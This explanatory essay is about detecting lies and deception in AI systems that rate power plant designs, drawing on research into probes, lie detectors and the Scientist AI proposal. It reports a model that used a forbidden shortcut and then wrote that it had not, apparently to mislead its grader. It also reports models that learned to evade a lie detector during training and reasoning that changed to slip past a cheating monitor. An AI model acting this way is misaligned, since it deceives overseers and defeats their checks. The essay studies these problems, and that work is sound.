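A probe can find a pattern that matches the truth without that pattern being anything the oracle believes. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about things the system is in a position to know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic, so it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
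- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the system relies on it in producing its output.

Current models can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies. The models then answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions. It is hard to say whether such a model believes a fact from the biographies, such as that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza.

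People can test the use condition most directly, by changing the activations and watching the output. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered an explanation from "rabbit" to "mouse" and fed the corresponding change back into the model, its planned rhyme changed about half the time. But if an oracle lies by saying "safe" whatever it believes, changing its belief about the plant won't change the verdict. Testers would need another output that depends on the belief, such as its advice on where to put the control room.

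In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take a more practical view. Like Evans and colleagues, they attribute to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour. On this view, the best evidence of a lie is an action that contradicts the words, as when a man says the ice is thick but walks around the pond. An oracle takes no actions except answering, so the restriction meant to make it safer also removes the best evidence about what it believes.

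The content of a belief can be indefinite even when there is plenty of behaviour to infer it from. In Smith and colleagues' example, someone arrives at work and says the keycard is at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes it is on the bed, in a coat or just somewhere in the house. An oracle's beliefs about safety could be much less definite. Suppose the oracle represents a plant as a spread of possible energy flows and has no single quantity for safety. A probe trained on familiar plants might find a combination of activations that means "the reactor stays below its rated pressure". This gives the same answer as "nobody gets hurt" on those plants, but it would give the wrong answer on a plant that can release poison at low pressure, even though the probe had read the activations correctly.

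Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking about events they can define, such as whether anyone within a kilometre will need hospital treatment in the next forty years. They could also fit several probes that match all their labels and hold back any design on which the probes disagree. Disagreement would be a warning that the labels leave the meaning of "safe" unclear, but agreement would be weaker evidence, because every probe might have learned the reviewers' opinion.

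### Finding examples of known lies

To test a lie detector, people need examples they know to be lies and examples they know to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are hard to get for the lies that matter most. They call these lies strategic deception, meaning that a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They identify three difficulties in labelling an example.

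A model may give a false answer by reflex rather than as a planned lie. An opossum deceives predators by instinct when it plays dead, while a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector that works on it may be detecting the reflex and could miss a planned lie.

The model may also be playing a part. In one published test, a model is told that it is guarding documents under the White House, that there has been a breach, and that the President has come to ask about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked it who would write such instructions, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. The test would count the answer as dishonest, but if the model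 was playing a part, it wasn't lying, just as an actor who says false lines on stage isn't lying to the audience.

Or the instructions may have changed what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. But in the White House test, it nearly always stopped playing the role once they asked. They conclude that the Qwen instruction may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

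The obvious workarounds face the same difficulty. Researchers could look for any statement that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still have to know what it believes. Training a chosen belief into a model and then training it to deny that belief is promising, but the first step sometimes fails, and researchers can't check by asking the model because it has learned to deny the belief. They could also develop a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues leave open that this could work, but say that nobody can currently test whether it has.

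In the plant example, reviewers lack the ground truth to test the detector, just as they lacked it to check the designs. To measure how well the detector catches lies about hidden flaws, they would need a set of verdicts on such flaws with each lie marked. Even an explosion would show only that a verdict of "safe" was false, not whether the oracle had lied or overlooked the flaw. Reviewers would also need to know what the oracle believed, which is harder to establish than whether a plant is safe. They could make the oracle lie about the 70 flaws they can see. If the detector caught 300 such lies in a row, the rule of three would put its miss rate for lies of that kind below 1%, but it would give no limit for lies about chemistry that the reviewers don't know.

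Researchers can get some indirect evidence without an answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was in a test, so they changed things that ought to raise or lower the suspicion. References to testing in the explanations were more common in tests than in ordinary use, tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and rose or fell when they pushed the activations in the matching direction. This is good evidence that the measurement follows the belief, though the researchers say it doesn't reveal how strong the belief is. Engineers could do the same with a known danger by making it gradually worse in the drawings, but they wouldn't know what to change to test for a hidden flaw.

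### Putting the detector into the reward

Once developers have a detector, they will be tempted to train against it, because an alarm costs less than an expert. Cundy and Gleave tested what happens. They simulated labellers who preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector caught it, with these values:

| Answer | Value |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

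If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, lying is worth 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the truth is worth once *d* exceeds one third. An oracle that couldn't tell which lies would be caught should therefore be honest even with a mediocre detector. But a lie that reliably gets past the detector is still worth the most, so the oracle still has an incentive to find one.

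Both outcomes occurred. When the model learned from a fixed collection of better and worse answers, it lied in fewer than 25% of cases afterwards for realistic detectors. In the other training method, the model wrote its own answers and received a reward for each, which let it explore. This sometimes produced models that evaded the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. It produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to the starting model. Cundy and Gleave add that the starting models had already been trained to be honest, so other models might behave differently.

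In this experiment, the detector examined only the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training. The trained model could therefore evade it only by choosing different words. If developers applied the detector to the oracle's own activations during training, the oracle might also learn to represent its beliefs in a form that the detector doesn't recognise. The researchers could count the lies because each one contradicted a fact in the instructions. With the plants, reviewers would see the alarms stop but wouldn't know whether the lies had stopped too.

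Developers could keep the detector out of the reward and use it only to inspect finished oracles. Suppose half of their training runs produce a liar, and the detector flags 90% of liars and no honest oracles. If they discard every oracle it flags, the chance that one they keep is a liar is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. That is much lower than 50%, but training and discarding more oracles doesn't reduce it further. The chance rises if the developers adjust their methods after each failure until the detector stops flagging oracles, because they are then training against the detector themselves.

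### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it directly. If an oracle writes "the by-product will make this explode, but the reviewers won't notice", researchers can label its verdict dishonest with little doubt. Smith and colleagues consider this a sound source of labels for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. But a detector developed on these labels might recognise only the lies that a model has put into words, which reviewers could catch by reading the reasoning.

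A model's written reasoning can also leave out its motives or its awareness of being tested. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers found that the model once used a programming shortcut it was supposed to avoid, then added a line to its program saying it hadn't. Nothing the model wrote explained why, but the explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. In tests of Opus 4.6, such explanations indicated that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote about being tested.

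Training can make this worse. Cundy and Gleave describe earlier work in which developers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Smith and colleagues warn that future models might also write their reasoning in a code that a monitor can't read, or reason without words. Reviewers should still read an oracle's reasoning, since an open admission is strong evidence. They can conclude much less from finding no admission, and even less if the oracle's reward has ever depended on its written reasoning.

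### A predictor that separates claims from facts

All these methods try to find out what a finished system believes. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, that would have no goals of its own. One part would develop theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, whereas Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody made a claim, and would estimate separately whether the claim is true.

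For the plants, this distinction could matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous by-product forms, and an experienced engineer approves the design. A system that trusts engineers to be right 95% of the time would lower the risk to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%.

But if engineers don't know about the by-product, they are just as likely to approve the plant when the by-product forms as when it doesn't. A predictor that accounted for this would not treat "the engineer says it is safe" as evidence about the by-product, and would leave the risk at 10%. The reviewers' 30 wrong labels would also distort its predictions less, because it would score well by explaining why reviewers wrote "safe", without treating the labels as correct.

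One objection is that the data don't fix the meaning of "X is true" where people don't know the answer. The predictor observes claims and measurements, and people have to identify its internal estimate of truth using examples they understand. In those examples, "this is true" and "careful experts would eventually accept this" are either both correct or both incorrect. A predictor could therefore keep claims and facts separate and still report what experts would accept when asked for a fact, and it would then call the 30 plants safe. Keeping claims and facts separate lets the system store what people say without treating it as true, which should make honest answers easier to learn but doesn't guarantee them.

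Another objection is that the predictor would ideally weigh every theory that fits the data, but there are far too many, so it has to approximate. If its approximation leaves out the theory with the by-product, it will honestly report a risk that is too low. Developers might also give the predictor goals after all, since companies will pay for systems that act, and anyone can attach a good predictor to a program that carries out whichever plan the predictor rates most likely to succeed.
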